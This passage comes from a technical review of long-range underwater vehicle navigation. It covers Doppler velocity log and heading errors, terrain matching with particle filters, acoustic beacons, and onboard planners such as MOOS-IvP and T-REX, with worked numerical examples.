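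Suppose the prediction is 0.80 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.04 m/s, and the log measures 0.77 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. The variances are 0.0016 and 0.0004, so the Kalman gain K is 0.8. The new estimate is 0.776 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.018 m/s, slightly lower than the log's. If the log gives no reading, the filter skips the update, and the estimate's variance P grows by the process noise variance Q at each step.

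In a real vehicle, x is a list that includes position, velocity and orientation, and often the sensors' own biases. F and P become matrices, and the prediction uses the accelerometer and gyroscope readings. P also records how errors in different quantities are related, so a velocity reading can help correct a tilt error. But the log does not measure position, so the uncertainty in position keeps growing even when the log works perfectly.

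The filter's calculated uncertainty, P, may be too small. If the speed log reads 0.5% fast and the filter's designers assumed only random errors, the vehicle could be several kilometres from its estimated position with a calculated uncertainty of a few hundred metres. Its planner would then leave too little clearance around obstacles. Some researchers use neural networks to adjust Q, the filter's process noise covariance, during the mission. Damari and colleagues report that one such method improved position accuracy by about half over a standard filter on data from the Mediterranean. Such methods should help when the noise changes, but they can't detect a steady error that leaves no trace in the sensor readings.

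### What small errors add up to over 1,000 km

After 1,000 km, an error of 0.1% of distance travelled puts the vehicle 1 km ahead of or behind its calculated position. A steady heading error of 0.05° puts it about 0.87 km to one side (1,000 km × tan 0.05°). Because these two errors are at right angles, they combine to about 1.3 km.

Both targets are hard to meet. *DVL Integration With Autonomous Underwater Gliders for Navigation* (Billings, Phung and Camilli, 2025) lists a specified long-term error of 0.3% of speed plus 0.2 cm/s for one commercial Doppler velocity log. At 0.77 m/s, that is 0.56% of speed, or a position error of 5.6 km after 1,000 km. Heading errors can cause even larger position errors.

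| Heading error | Sideways error after 1,000 km | Origin of the heading figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05° | 0.87 km | Illustration |
| 0.42° | 7.3 km | Conventional alignment of a DVL with a high-grade inertial system, Damari and colleagues |
| 0.46° | 8.0 km | Neural network finding north in two minutes on a moored surface vehicle, Damari and colleagues |
| 0.9° | 16 km | Neural network aligning a DVL with a cheaper inertial system, using sea-trial data, Damari and colleagues |
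| 3° | 52 km | Magnetic compass in the high Arctic, earlier work cited by Billings and colleagues |

The three figures from Damari and colleagues are for methods that take a couple of minutes at most. A crew preparing for a month-long mission could spend longer on calibration and should get closer to 0.05 degrees.

Position error also depends on the shape of the route. Jalving, Gade and colleagues (2004) explain in *DVL Velocity Aiding in the HUGIN 1000 Integrated Inertial Navigation System* that slowly changing DVL errors cause a roughly linear drift on a straight course but tend to cancel out when the vehicle goes back and forth along parallel lines. Errors also cancel on a round trip if they are constant scale and heading errors, which stretch and rotate the whole track about its starting point, so the position error they cause disappears when the vehicle returns there.

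On the 30-day mission, errors of 0.1% and 0.05 degrees would put the vehicle about 0.9 km from its planned position when it reached the survey area, 700 km away. It would survey the wrong strip of seabed and still return almost exactly to its recovery point. An accurate return is therefore weak evidence that the survey data came from the right place.

### When the seabed is out of range

Most vehicles' logs can reach the seabed only from within a few hundred metres. Beyond that, a log can still pick up echoes from particles drifting in the water, which give the vehicle's speed through the water. Its velocity over the ground is that velocity plus the velocity of the current:

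v(ground) = v(through water) + v(current)

Measuring speed through the water can stop the inertial system's velocity error from growing without limit, but it can't reveal a steady current, which carries the vehicle and the particles in the water along together. The accelerometers don't help much either, because they respond to changes in motion and a steady current causes none. An unknown current of 0.1 m/s would add 8.6 km of error a day, or about 90 km over the mission's ten-and-a-half-day outward transit. While the log can reach the seabed, even a strong current adds little error to the position estimate, though it may still push the vehicle off its route or behind schedule.

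A vehicle can estimate the current layer by layer as it dives. At the surface, satellite fixes show how fast it is drifting, which gives the current in the top layer. On the way down, it measures how each layer moves relative to the one above. An error in one layer carries into all the layers below it, and the current can change after the vehicle has passed. When the seabed comes within the log's range, the vehicle can measure the error in its estimate of the current and correct part of the accumulated position error.

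Under ice, the vehicle can point a log upwards and measure its speed relative to the ice, but the ice also moves. Billings and colleagues saw ice in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska, drift about 10 km a day. They class such measurements as absolute velocity references, but this is true only if the vehicle knows how the ice is moving. Even a vehicle that knows its position over the seabed accurately may return to where its hole in the ice used to be, because the hole drifts with the ice. In 2010 and 2011, an Explorer vehicle mapped the seabed in Canada's High Arctic from a camp that drifted up to 25 km a day. It found its way back by homing in on sound beacons.

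### Gliders in the Beaufort Sea

Gliders have too little power and space for a good inertial system, which is a serious handicap under ice. On one 155.6 km track in the Davis Strait, a Seaglider's dead-reckoning error reached nearly half the distance travelled. Phung, Billings and colleagues report this figure in *An Autonomous Underwater Glider with Improved Onboard Navigation for Unattended Mapping*. To reduce such errors, they added a 600 kHz DVL, a low-cost orientation sensor and a small computer to a Slocum glider. The navigation equipment and a mapping sonar together draw less than 15 W, but would still use up to 10.8 kWh in 30 days.

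The new computer steers the glider by moving its targets. If the original flight computer's position estimate is 300 m further east than the new one, the new computer moves the target 300 m east so that the glider ends up at the intended place. Sea trials in July and August 2023 covered three legs in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts, and nine in the Beaufort Sea, each between 0.4 and 3.1 km long. When the glider surfaced, the new estimate was wrong by an average of 11% of the distance travelled, compared with 44% for the original system.

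The comparison makes the new system look somewhat better than it is. The original software assumes a standard glider on a sawtooth path, whereas this glider had different wings and a propeller and stayed near a constant depth. An 11% error is also far too large for a long voyage, since the glider's estimated position would be off by 110 km after 1,000 km.

Billings and colleagues traced much of the error to heading. They put the possible misalignment between the log and the orientation sensor at up to 2 degrees, which would add an error of about 3.5% of the distance traveled. The magnetic compass may have added up to another 5%, because the Earth's magnetic field is almost vertical in that region and its horizontal part, which a compass follows, is weak. A sensor that finds true north would avoid this problem but needs more power and space. Some of the apparent error came from the glider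 drifting on the surface after dives while it waited for a satellite fix, which accounted for about 18 m on one leg.

In rough weather on the last day, the log unexpectedly lost track of the seabed several times for more than a minute, possibly because of noise from breaking waves. Its measurements relative to the water were less affected. On one leg, a track based only on the seabed measurements ended more than 100 m from the satellite fix, while the full system, which switched between seabed and water measurements, ended less than 40 m from it. A navigation program should therefore check the quality of seabed measurements before using them instead of water measurements.

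Grounded ice made it too dangerous to go under the edge of the ice sheet, so the trials did not test the hardest case. The team instead worked among scattered floes in about 30 m of water, where the seabed was always within range, and did not attempt the longer missions they had planned under the ice.

### The P3AUV project in Loch Ness

The British project Precise Positioning for Persistent Autonomous Underwater Vehicles (P3AUV) aimed to keep a vehicle's position accurate to less than 1 m without external references, UST Media reported in 2020. A vehicle with an error of 0.1% of distance travelled would reach that limit after 1 km. The equipment maker Sonardyne led the two-year, £1.4 million project, with the National Oceanography Centre and L3Harris as partners.

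Sonardyne's *Extending the limits of autonomous system* describes a navigation system for the Autosub Long Range, the project's test vehicle. The vehicle normally navigates with a low-power inertial sensor and separate Doppler instruments. The team added a more accurate system that combines an inertial unit, a Doppler velocity log (DVL) and a pressure sensor, and planned to save energy by using it together with the low-power sensors. A second DVL pointed upwards so that the vehicle could measure the currents layer by layer as it dived and surfaced.

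The final trials took place in Loch Ness, Scotland, in December 2019. According to UST Media, the new system performed several times better in unaided tests than any product Sonardyne then sold. *Sonardyne proves new long-endurance navigation capabilities in Loch Ness* (Lee, 2019), the company's announcement, quotes a Sonardyne manager as saying that the project had proven vehicles could stay accurate over long distances without outside help. Neither account gives a drift rate or the length of the test runs. A deep, quiet lake with a stable sound speed is also much easier to navigate than the open sea, so the trials don't establish whether the project met its 1 m goal or how the system would perform over 1,000 km.

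### Learned models of the vehicle's motion

A vehicle without a DVL can also predict its speed from how it responds to its own propellers. Hegrenæs et al. (2007), in *Towards Model-Aided Navigation of Underwater Vehicles*, proposed doing this with equations for the forces on the vehicle and an estimate of the water current. Zhou and colleagues replace the equations with three small neural networks, one each for forward, sideways and vertical speed. The inputs are acceleration, turning rate, orientation, depth, motor commands, and battery voltage and current. The networks are trained to match DVL readings and can then work without a DVL.

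The team trained the networks on about 25 minutes of data from a small vehicle in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, and tested them on recordings of three other runs, each 140 to 285 m long and lasting 6 to 10 minutes. The vehicle never steered by the networks' output. Each run's largest error, scaled up to an hour, averaged 93 m with the networks and 104 m with the DVL.

That difference is too small to mean much. The networks did better on two runs and worse on the third, and results varied far more between runs than between methods. The reference track was also just the DVL track, adjusted to match satellite fixes at the surface. Both methods had position errors of about 6% of the distance travelled, so the networks were compared with a poor DVL system.

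Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks did better on two of the runs because those had stronger currents, which the networks may have partly detected through the motors' power use, but they say this needs more data. There is reason to doubt this explanation, because a DVL that is tracking the seabed measures speed over the ground regardless of the current. The team also inferred the currents from the gap between the DVL track and the satellite fixes, and a poorly calibrated compass or DVL could produce a similar gap.

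None of the networks' inputs measures the current directly, and the team chose training runs where the current had little effect. Such a model could fill in when a log fails for a few minutes, but in deep water it would miss a steady current, as a measurement of speed through the water does. It also works only for the vehicle that supplied the training data. Zhou and colleagues advise operators who remove the log after training to fit a dummy of the same shape and underwater weight, because a change in drag would make the predictions wrong. Marine growth on the hull could have the same effect on a mission of several weeks.

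## Position fixes without satellites

A submerged vehicle can correct the error that builds up in dead reckoning by using the shape of the seabed, sound from beacons at known positions, the Earth's gravity and magnetic fields, or objects in view of a camera. All of these methods depend on work done before departure, such as mapping the seabed or placing the beacons.

### Matching the seabed to a map

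Terrain-aided navigation finds a vehicle's position by matching measured water depths to a stored map. The vehicle calculates the water depth by adding its own depth, measured with a pressure sensor, to its height above the seabed, measured with sonar. One reading is almost never enough, because many places on a map have the same depth. A series of readings along a track is much more distinctive.

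A standard Kalman filter describes position as one best estimate with a spread around it. This suits terrain matching badly, since the readings may fit several separate places equally well. Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues, in *Terrain-Aided Navigation for Long-Endurance and Deep-Rated Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, use a particle filter instead. It keeps thousands of candidate positions, called particles, and works as follows:

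1. When the seabed comes within sonar range, the program scatters N candidates around the dead-reckoned position, as widely as the likely error, and gives each a weight of 1/N.
2. It moves every candidate by the vehicle's measured motion since the last step, plus a small random displacement to allow for errors in that measurement.
3. It looks up the map depth at each candidate and multiplies the candidate's weight by a factor that shrinks as the mismatch with the measured depth grows.
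4. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the candidates as the vehicle's position.
5. If a few candidates hold most of the weight, it resamples. It copies the heavy candidates, drops most of the light ones and makes all the weights equal again.

The weighting in step 3 is:

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp( −(z − h(xᵢ))² / 2σ² )

Here z is the measured depth, h(xᵢ) is the map depth at candidate i, and σ is the standard deviation of the combined map and sensor errors. The program resamples when the effective number of candidates, 1/Σwᵢ², is below two-thirds of N. The random displacements then separate the copies, which would otherwise stay at the same point.

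### Three candidates and two soundings

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have equal weights, and σ is 20 m. The vehicle measures a depth of 3,000 m. It then travels 1 km north, so the program moves all three candidates 1 km north. The vehicle now measures a depth of 2,970 m.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map depth at the first sounding | 3,010 m | 2,990 m | 3,040 m |
| Weight after measuring 3,000 m | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
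| Map depth 1 km further north | 2,960 m | 3,020 m | 2,980 m |
| Weight after measuring 2,970 m | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

At the first sounding, A and B are both wrong by 10 m, so each gets a factor of 0.88. C is wrong by 40 m and gets a factor of 0.14. A and B now have equal weight, and the weighted average lies roughly midway between them, where the vehicle is unlikely to be. The second sounding fits A and C equally well, but C already had little weight, and B is now wrong by 50 m. The effective number of candidates is 1.4, below the threshold of 2, so the program resamples. It keeps two or three copies of A and at most one of B or C.

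### Flat seabeds, coarse maps and repeated shapes

On a flat seabed, every candidate has the same map depth, so the weights don't change and the cloud of candidates spreads as it would under dead reckoning alone. On a slope, a depth error of σ corresponds to a horizontal distance of σ / tan(slope). In 3,500 m of water, the error model that Salavasidis and colleagues use gives a σ of about 42 m, nearly all of it from the map. One sounding then fixes the position to within about 470 m on a 5-degree slope and about 4.8 km on a half-degree slope.

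A depth sounding helps locate a vehicle only in the uphill and downhill direction, not along a depth contour. A vehicle that follows a contour can therefore get far ahead of or behind its estimated position without any mismatch between the measured and charted depths. Following contours is otherwise sensible because it keeps the vehicle away from steep ground.

Maps of the deep ocean are often coarse. *Terrain-Aided Navigation for Long-Range AUVs in Dynamic Under-Mapped Environments* (Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues) describes a world map from 2014 whose cells are about 920 m wide at the equator. About 82% of the cells contain no depth measurement, so software filled them in from the surrounding data. A hill between two survey tracks may therefore be missing from the map. The international project Seabed 2030 aims to map about 73% of the ocean in 400 m cells and most of the rest more finely.

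Repeated terrain shapes can also lead to a false position. If two valleys have similar depths and slopes, a group of candidates can survive in each until the vehicle reaches a place where the two differ. But a map error may make the wrong valley match the measurements better for long enough that resampling eliminates every candidate in the right one. The remaining candidates then cluster tightly around a false position, and the program reports a small error because it calculates uncertainty from their spread.

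### Trials in the Southern Ocean

In April 2017, an Autosub Long Range built for depths of up to 6,000 m ran three missions in the Orkney Passage, north-east of the Antarctic Peninsula. The longest covered 194 km in 77 hours and reached a depth of nearly 3,700 m. The vehicle travelled at 0.7 m/s about 90 m above the seabed and navigated by dead reckoning. Salavasidis and colleagues later tested terrain matching on the recorded data, using 5,000 candidates and a map with 50 m cells made from ships' sonar surveys. The depth readings came from the DVL already on board, so the method needed no extra sonar.

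In their later study, they replaced speed over the seabed with speed through the water, estimated from the propeller's rotation, to imitate a vehicle in mid-water, too far up for its DVL to reach the bottom. This made the problem harder because the program had to estimate the current as well as the position. They also made coarser maps, keeping one randomly chosen 50 m cell out of every 64 for the 400 m version.

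The table gives the average position error in kilometres.

| Mission length | Seabed speed, no matching | Seabed speed, 50 m map | Water speed, no matching | Water speed, 50 m map | Water speed, 400 m map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 km | 1.17 | 0.16 | 2.6 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 116 km | 0.36 | 0.11 | 13 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| 194 km | 0.40 | 0.15 | 14.5 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Matching helped most when the vehicle could not measure its speed over the seabed. Currents in the passage sometimes exceeded 0.6 m/s, and without matching, the calculated position was about 40 km off by the end of the longest mission. On that mission, the 200 m map gave the same average error as the 50 m map, and only the 400 m map was clearly worse.

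The gain was more modest when speed over the seabed was available. It was inflated on the 61 km mission because the compass and the DVL were misaligned by about a degree. The team measured the misalignment from that mission's data and corrected it for the other two, where matching cut the average error by 60 to 70%.

A research ship provided the reference positions by tracking the vehicle with sonar, and they cover only 1.4 to 3.9% of the distance travelled. Many are from the start of a mission, when matching had just begun and was least accurate, so the averages may understate its overall accuracy. But they would not include any error that occurred far from the ship.

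The mid-water test was also easier than a real mid-water mission because the soundings still came from 90 m above the seabed, as often as every two seconds. The National Oceanography Centre has built a mid-water echo-sounder that reaches 4,000 m, but it takes a reading only about once a minute. All the matching took place after the missions, so the vehicle never used the results to steer. Salavasidis and colleagues warn that sudden jumps in the estimated position could make a vehicle's steering unstable.

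### A simulated Arctic crossing

In *Terrain-Aided Navigation with Coarse Maps*, Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues simulated a crossing of about 3,250 km under the ice from Svalbard to Point Barrow, Alaska, which takes about nine weeks at 0.6 m/s. The vehicle stays at a depth of 1,000 m and measures the depth of the water once a minute. Its map has 500 m cells, but multibeam sonar surveys cover only 11% of the Arctic Ocean, so most of the map is interpolated. The team set the largest acceptable position error at 100 km, which they considered accurate enough for the vehicle to avoid danger on the way and surface in ice-free water at the end.

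Without matching, the vehicle finished as much as 420 km from its calculated position with a gyrocompass, which finds true north from the Earth's rotation, and as much as 2,400 km with a magnetic compass. These figures are deliberately pessimistic because the simulation set the heading error to its expected maximum and kept it in the same direction for the whole voyage.

To test matching, the team treated the existing map as the true seabed and gave the vehicle a distorted copy. With the three milder levels of distortion, all 30 crossings stayed within the limit. The average error was 2 to 4 km and the worst was 71 km. With the two harshest levels, the program lost the vehicle's position on seven of 40 crossings. Two of the failures began in a large, poorly mapped region where the soundings were of little use. In the other five, the candidates settled on a false position where the seabed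 looked similar. The better compass didn't help, since four of the failures occurred with it and three with the magnetic one.

The 3 to 4 km averages for the harsher maps exclude the failed crossings. The failure rate matters more for a vehicle under ice, because one that surfaces in the wrong place may be impossible to recover.

The team then planned a new route that kept mainly to areas with real depth measurements. Even with the harshest distortion, all 40 crossings on this route succeeded, with average errors of 3 to 4 km and a maximum of 28 km. Dead reckoning on the same route had average errors of 181 km with the gyrocompass and 792 km with the magnetic compass. However, the new route is about 3,700 km long, and the gyrocompass uses so much power that it cuts the vehicle's range to about 3,600 km. A crossing would therefore need the magnetic compass or a start closer to the ice.

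Route choice probably matters as much in reality, but the success rate may not carry over. The errors in the distorted maps came from the same statistical model that the program used to judge the map's reliability, and in a real crossing that model could be wrong. The "true" seabed was also partly interpolated, so it was smoother than the real one in places.

### Acoustic beacons

A beacon at a known position can give a fix even over a flat seabed. In a long-baseline system, several beacons stand on the seabed, usually a few kilometres apart. The vehicle sends a pulse, each beacon replies, and the delay t gives the distance r = ct/2, where c is the speed of sound. Each distance satisfies:

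rᵢ² = (x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the position of beacon i. The vehicle knows its depth z, so two beacons leave two possible positions, and a third is needed to tell which is correct. Salavasidis and colleagues give the accuracy of acoustic systems as a few centimetres to a few metres, over ranges of 100 m to 10 km.

Installing the beacons and measuring their positions normally takes a ship. In the Loch Ness project mentioned earlier, an uncrewed boat measured their positions by itself, according to Sonardyne's account in Marine Technology News, *AUV Project Boosts Endurance, Navigation Capabilities*.

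A single beacon is cheaper, but one range only places the vehicle somewhere on a circle around it. The vehicle can take several ranges as it moves and look for the position where its dead-reckoned track fits all of them. If the track is straight, its mirror image on the other side of the beacon fits equally well, so the vehicle has to turn. *A Beacon Based Solution for Autonomous UUVs GNSS-Denied Stealthy Navigation* cites research in which a surface vehicle located an underwater target best by circling it.

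If the beacons transmit at fixed times, a covert vehicle only has to listen, but it needs an accurate clock. A clock that drifts by one part in 100 million is 26 milliseconds off after 30 days, which adds a 39 m error to each range. With at least one more beacon than it needs for position, the vehicle can also calculate the clock error, as satellite receivers do.

The January 2026 beacon proposal would have drones drop beacons along a route from the edge of the continental shelf to the shore. Each beacon is audible up to 2,000 m away, and software spaces them so that each serves an equal volume of water. A vehicle heads for a beacon's expected position until it hears the signal, then circles the beacon to locate itself precisely. The proposal gives no figure for accuracy. It demonstrates the software with five beacons and five vehicles on a digital map off Sardinia, using a simplified ocean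 in which layers of water don't weaken the signal. The beacons can drift, and anyone else within range can hear them, which reveals the route even if the vehicles stay hidden.

One such beacon at the survey area might be enough for the 30-day mission, because the 0.9 km arrival error calculated earlier is well within its range. With the commercial DVL's 0.56% speed error, however, the vehicle would be 3.9 km off and might never hear the beacon.

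### POSYDON and ocean-wide positioning

Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres, so a few powerful transmitters might cover a whole ocean basin. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, describes its programme with this aim in *POSYDON*. A submerged vehicle would determine its position continuously by measuring its distance from a few sources. Draper's *Improving Stealth Capabilities for Undersea Vehicles* compares the anchored transmitters to a constellation of navigation satellites. Draper led one team and BAE Systems another, according to iConnect007's *BAE Systems to Develop Undersea Navigation and Positioning System for U.S. Navy*.

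Sound speed is the main difficulty at these distances. If the vehicle's value for sound speed is wrong by 0.1%, a range of 500 km is wrong by 500 m. Sound also takes several paths through the layers of the ocean, and the receiver has to work out which arrival followed which path. The project therefore included forecasts of both the ocean and how sound would travel through it, as MIT MSEAS's *Precision Ocean Interrogation, Navigation, and Timing (POINT)* describes.

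POSYDON was still in its first phase in March 2017, according to DSIAC's *POSYDON* (2017). MIT MSEAS lists sea exercises in early 2017 and August 2018, with an engineering test in between. These tests don't establish that the programme produced a working navigation service.

Acoustics Today (2020) reports a related long-range method with an estimated uncertainty of less than 100 m. Another method achieved about 60 m without an initial estimate of when the sound would arrive. It was tested on recordings from underwater microphones at known positions in the Philippine Sea, which is less demanding than guiding a vehicle in real time. Either result would be accurate enough for an ocean crossing, but not for inspecting a pipeline.

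### Gravity, magnetism and quantum sensors

A particle filter can also use a map of gravity or of the Earth's magnetic field, with measured field strength in place of depth. Unlike terrain matching, neither method requires the vehicle to emit sonar pulses. In 2021, Salavasidis and colleagues noted that researchers had tried magnetic matching on real vehicles but had used gravity matching for AUVs only in simulation.

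Gravity is hard to measure on a moving vehicle. It typically varies from one area of seabed to another by less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, and an accelerometer can't distinguish these variations from the vehicle's own acceleration. Magnetic sensors are smaller and simpler, but they also pick up the vehicle's motors and steel parts, and solar storms can change the field for minutes or hours. Like terrain matching, both methods need a good map and an area where the field varies.

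Quantum inertial sensors measure acceleration with a cloud of very cold atoms. Laser pulses split each atom's path in two and bring the paths back together, and acceleration shifts the resulting interference pattern by an angle of kaT². Here a is the acceleration, k depends on the laser's wavelength and T is the time between pulses. A longer T makes the sensor more sensitive but also gives the vehicle's vibration more time to disturb the measurement.

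Such a sensor does not provide a position fix or reduce gyroscope errors, so the vehicle also needs equally good gyroscopes. However, a quantum sensor that measures gravity could supply the readings for gravity matching, which does provide fixes.

### Cameras and sonar images

Cameras work only at short range under water, so they are more useful around a pier or reef than on an ocean crossing. University of Notre Dame's *Lost at sea no more* describes a system that stores a three-dimensional map of such a place as a collection of fuzzy ellipsoids. The vehicle compares its camera's view with the map and calculates a position and the probability that the position is correct. In a simulator, the calculated confidence fell when obstacles blocked the view or there was too little to see, and the vehicle paused or went back for another look. The team has also run a small vehicle in a Wisconsin lake,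 but that trial was for environmental monitoring and isn't evidence of how accurate the positioning is.

A vehicle with no map can build one as it travels, using features that appear in successive camera or sonar images. This limits drift only when the vehicle returns to a place it has already mapped, so errors keep accumulating on a one-way transit. Zhou and colleagues add that the method needs a powerful computer, which shortens the vehicle's endurance, and that different scenes may need different image processing.

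*BRINA* (2026) shows how the seabed can bias this kind of measurement. The method estimates how far a vehicle has moved between sonar images, taking the scale from its height above the bottom. In simulation, it overestimated each step by 3.9% on ground that sloped down at 2 to 6 degrees and underestimated it by 2.6% on ground that rose as steeply. The average error on nearly level ground was at most 0.3%. Over hills and valleys, the opposite errors would partly cancel, but travelling 100 km down a long slope could produce an error of almost 4 km.

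### Why a confident wrong fix is dangerous

Suppose a vehicle's dead-reckoned position happens to be correct, with a calculated standard deviation of 1 km. Terrain matching then produces a false fix 2.5 km away, with a calculated standard deviation of 50 m. The usual Kalman filter update gives the fix 99.75% of the weight. The vehicle's estimated position is now wrong by almost 2.5 km, with a calculated standard deviation of 50 m.

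Without the false fix, the planner would have allowed for an error of 2 or 3 km. It might have taken a longer route around a seamount or stopped well short of a maritime border. These precautions take time and energy, so the false fix leads the planner to drop them when the vehicle needs them most.

The false fix can also prevent a later correction. A common consistency test divides the squared distance between a new fix and the current estimate by the sum of their variances:

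d² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

Here z is the new fix, x is the current estimate, and P and R are their variances. The program might reject any fix with a d² above 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations. The false fix passes this test, with a d² of about 6. If a beacon then gives the true position to within 50 m, d² is about 1,250, and the program rejects this correct fix. The test works only if the calculated uncertainty is realistic, so a vehicle whose DVL has an unsuspected steady error may reject good fixes from the start.

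When fixes arrive often, a program can identify outliers by comparing the fixes with one another. Salavasidis and colleagues used a standard method to do this in the Southern Ocean data, and removed 226 of about 11,000 positions measured by the ship's sonar. Such comparisons are little help to a vehicle that gets one fix a week.

Terrain matching can expose its own errors, because a false position should eventually stop fitting the map. Salavasidis and colleagues measure the fit after each sounding by adding up the candidates' weights before rescaling them. They keep a fast-changing and a slow-changing average of this total. If the fast average falls below 85% of the slow one, the program resets the filter and scatters the candidates over a wider area. For their coarsest map, they raised the threshold to 95%, which makes resets more likely.

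If the fit suddenly halved and stayed there, the 85% threshold would trigger a reset after eight soundings. But the test responds to a change in fit, so it can miss a false position that fits about as well as the true one did. If the fit worsens slowly, both averages fall together and the ratio may never reach the threshold.

Recovery can be hard, as one episode from the longest mission shows when replayed with the 400 m map. About 11 hours in, the candidates had settled on a false position, and the program reset the filter. The new cloud was too small, and the candidates settled on another false position. The program reset the filter again half an hour later, and a third time 15 minutes after that. The candidates then took almost three more hours to gather at the right place. Resets were still worthwhile overall, since without them the program lost the vehicle's position in two of ten runs.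 However, a reset can discard the correct group of candidates when several groups remain.

Caution about the map can also cause failures. In the Arctic simulation, the program used the least reliable part of the map beneath any candidate to judge them all, so it gave soundings almost no weight in poorly mapped areas. This makes false fixes less likely but lets drift build up, which led to the two failures in the large unmapped region. Comparing independent sources should be safer. Places where the seabed looks alike are unlikely to look alike on a magnetic map too, so a match to both maps would be stronger evidence than a close match to either alone.

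A realistic estimate of uncertainty also lets operators set a limit on it in advance. *Enabling Persistent Autonomy for Underwater Gliders with Ocean Model Predictions* (Stuntz, Kelly and Smith, 2016) combines terrain matching with forecasts of ocean currents. Using data from field trials, the method located a glider to within 100 m on paths of more than 2 km. It can make the glider surface for a satellite fix when the uncertainty in its position exceeds the limit. Under ice or on a covert mission, the vehicle would need a different instruction, such as returning to the last well-mapped area it crossed.

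## Planning and replanning on board

Planning software uses the vehicle's estimated position and the mission's goals to produce a route and a list of tasks. Replanning means changing the route, timing or tasks during the mission without asking an operator. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that routes planned from maps often become outdated or impossible partway through a mission because conditions change and sensor readings are uncertain. The software limits how far the vehicle can depart from the original plan.

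### Fixed scripts

The design that gives a vehicle the least freedom is a list of commands that it carries out in order. *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) describes this design on Sentry, a deep-sea survey vehicle at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Expert operators enter waypoints, survey zones and altitude changes, and a set of programs turns these into commands. Sentry has made more than 700 dives this way, and its operators can predict fairly well what it will do.

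The typical failure is a missed opportunity or a wasted dive. If Sentry's water sensors pick up signs of a hydrothermal vent while the vehicle is ahead of schedule, the script can't divert it for an hour to investigate, so the scientists have to budget for another dive. Operators can change the speed or altitude over an acoustic link, but they can't add a survey zone or a no-go area. They also can't query the software to find out why Sentry did something unexpected.

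A script can include if–then branches, but over 30 days without contact, currents, delays and faults can combine in too many ways to write a branch for each.

### Behaviours that compete for control

MOOS-IvP, an open-source system for marine vehicles, replaces the script with small programs called behaviours. Each handles one concern, such as reaching a waypoint, holding a depth or avoiding a collision. *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system combines them. MOOS-IvP takes in sensor readings, the position estimate and any commands from people, and outputs a desired heading, speed and depth. A separate computer, usually the manufacturer's own, then steers the vehicle.

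The system makes a new decision one to four times a second:

1. It reads the latest data and works out which mode the mission is in, such as surveying or returning.
2. Each behaviour that applies in that mode scores the possible combinations of heading, speed and depth.
3. The system multiplies each behaviour's scores by a weight and adds them up.
4. It selects the combination with the highest total.

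In symbols, the chosen action is:

x* = arg max Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(x)

Here x is a combination of heading, speed and depth, fᵢ(x) is the score from behaviour i, and wᵢ is that behaviour's weight.

Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for its waypoint and a ship lies ahead. The waypoint behaviour has a weight of 1, and the collision behaviour has a weight w that grows as the ship gets closer. The scores below are invented and, for simplicity, stay the same throughout.

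| Heading | Waypoint score | Collision score | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.75 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30° right | 80 | 30 | 95 | 102.5 | 140 |
| 90° right | 20 | 100 | 70 | 95 | 220 |

The vehicle first keeps going, then turns slightly, then sharply. Some older designs averaged the behaviours' preferred actions instead of adding up their scores. If one behaviour steered left around an obstacle and another steered right, the average could be a course straight into it. Adding up scores avoids this because a course that both behaviours score badly gets a low total.

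However, the weighted sum treats safety as one preference among several. If the collision behaviour's maximum weight were only 0.5, the vehicle in the table would never turn. Several minor preferences can also together outweigh an important one. People set most of the weights, or the rules that determine them, before departure, and Benjamin and colleagues say users often check them in simulation. Simulation can reveal problems only in the situations users think to test.

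A behaviour called OpRegion monitors the mission's hard limits, which are its boundary, maximum depth, height above the seabed and total time. It can only report an error that stops the vehicle, not steer the vehicle away from a limit. Benjamin and colleagues point out that most UUVs float up when they stop. That is usually safe in open water, but not under ice or on a covert mission.

MOOS-IvP also picks the best action for now rather than a sequence of actions, and its collision behaviour normally uses a 60-second horizon. Thierauf calls the system rigid and says it lacks long-range planning, though Benjamin and colleagues note that a behaviour can follow a plan from another program. By 2010 the system had run for several hundred hours in the water on at least four models of UUV and several surface craft, and Benjamin (2026) still teaches it at MIT.

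### Planners that work from goals

With a goal-based planner, people specify what the vehicle should achieve and the software works out the steps. The best-known example at sea is the Teleo-Reactive Executive (T-REX), from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California. *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (McGann, Py and colleagues, 2008) describes T-REX's inputs as goals with constraints, such as surveying a volume of water by a set time and within set depths. T-REX also has a model of what each action requires. For example, the vehicle must be at the surface to get a satellite fix. T-REX outputs a sequence of commands such as "descend" or "get a fix".

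Planning an entire mission takes too long to repeat every second, so T-REX divides the work. A mission manager plans up to the end of the mission, perhaps ten hours away. A navigator plans about a minute ahead, and a third program runs the vehicle's controls. Plans don't fix the exact time of every step, so a descent can take a little longer than expected without disrupting later steps. Once a second, T-REX compares the plan with what the vehicle has observed. If the two are inconsistent, it discards the plan and makes a new one.

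In Monterey Bay, a vehicle running T-REX looked for thin layers of suspended sediment and for a plume of water flowing out of an estuary. It had to take water samples inside them. The software kept a running probability that the vehicle was inside the feature:

pₜ(s) = a · P(c | s) · Σ P(s | s′) · pₜ₋₁(s′)

Here s is either "inside" or "outside", s′ is the previous state, c is the latest sensor reading, and a scales the two probabilities so that they add to 1. Suppose the probability of being inside is 20%, the vehicle has a 10% chance of crossing the edge between readings, and it then gets a reading that is four times as likely inside as outside. The probability rises to 58%, and a second such reading raises it to 84%. T-REX took a sample when "inside" was clearly more probable and the vehicle was far enough from its last sampling point.

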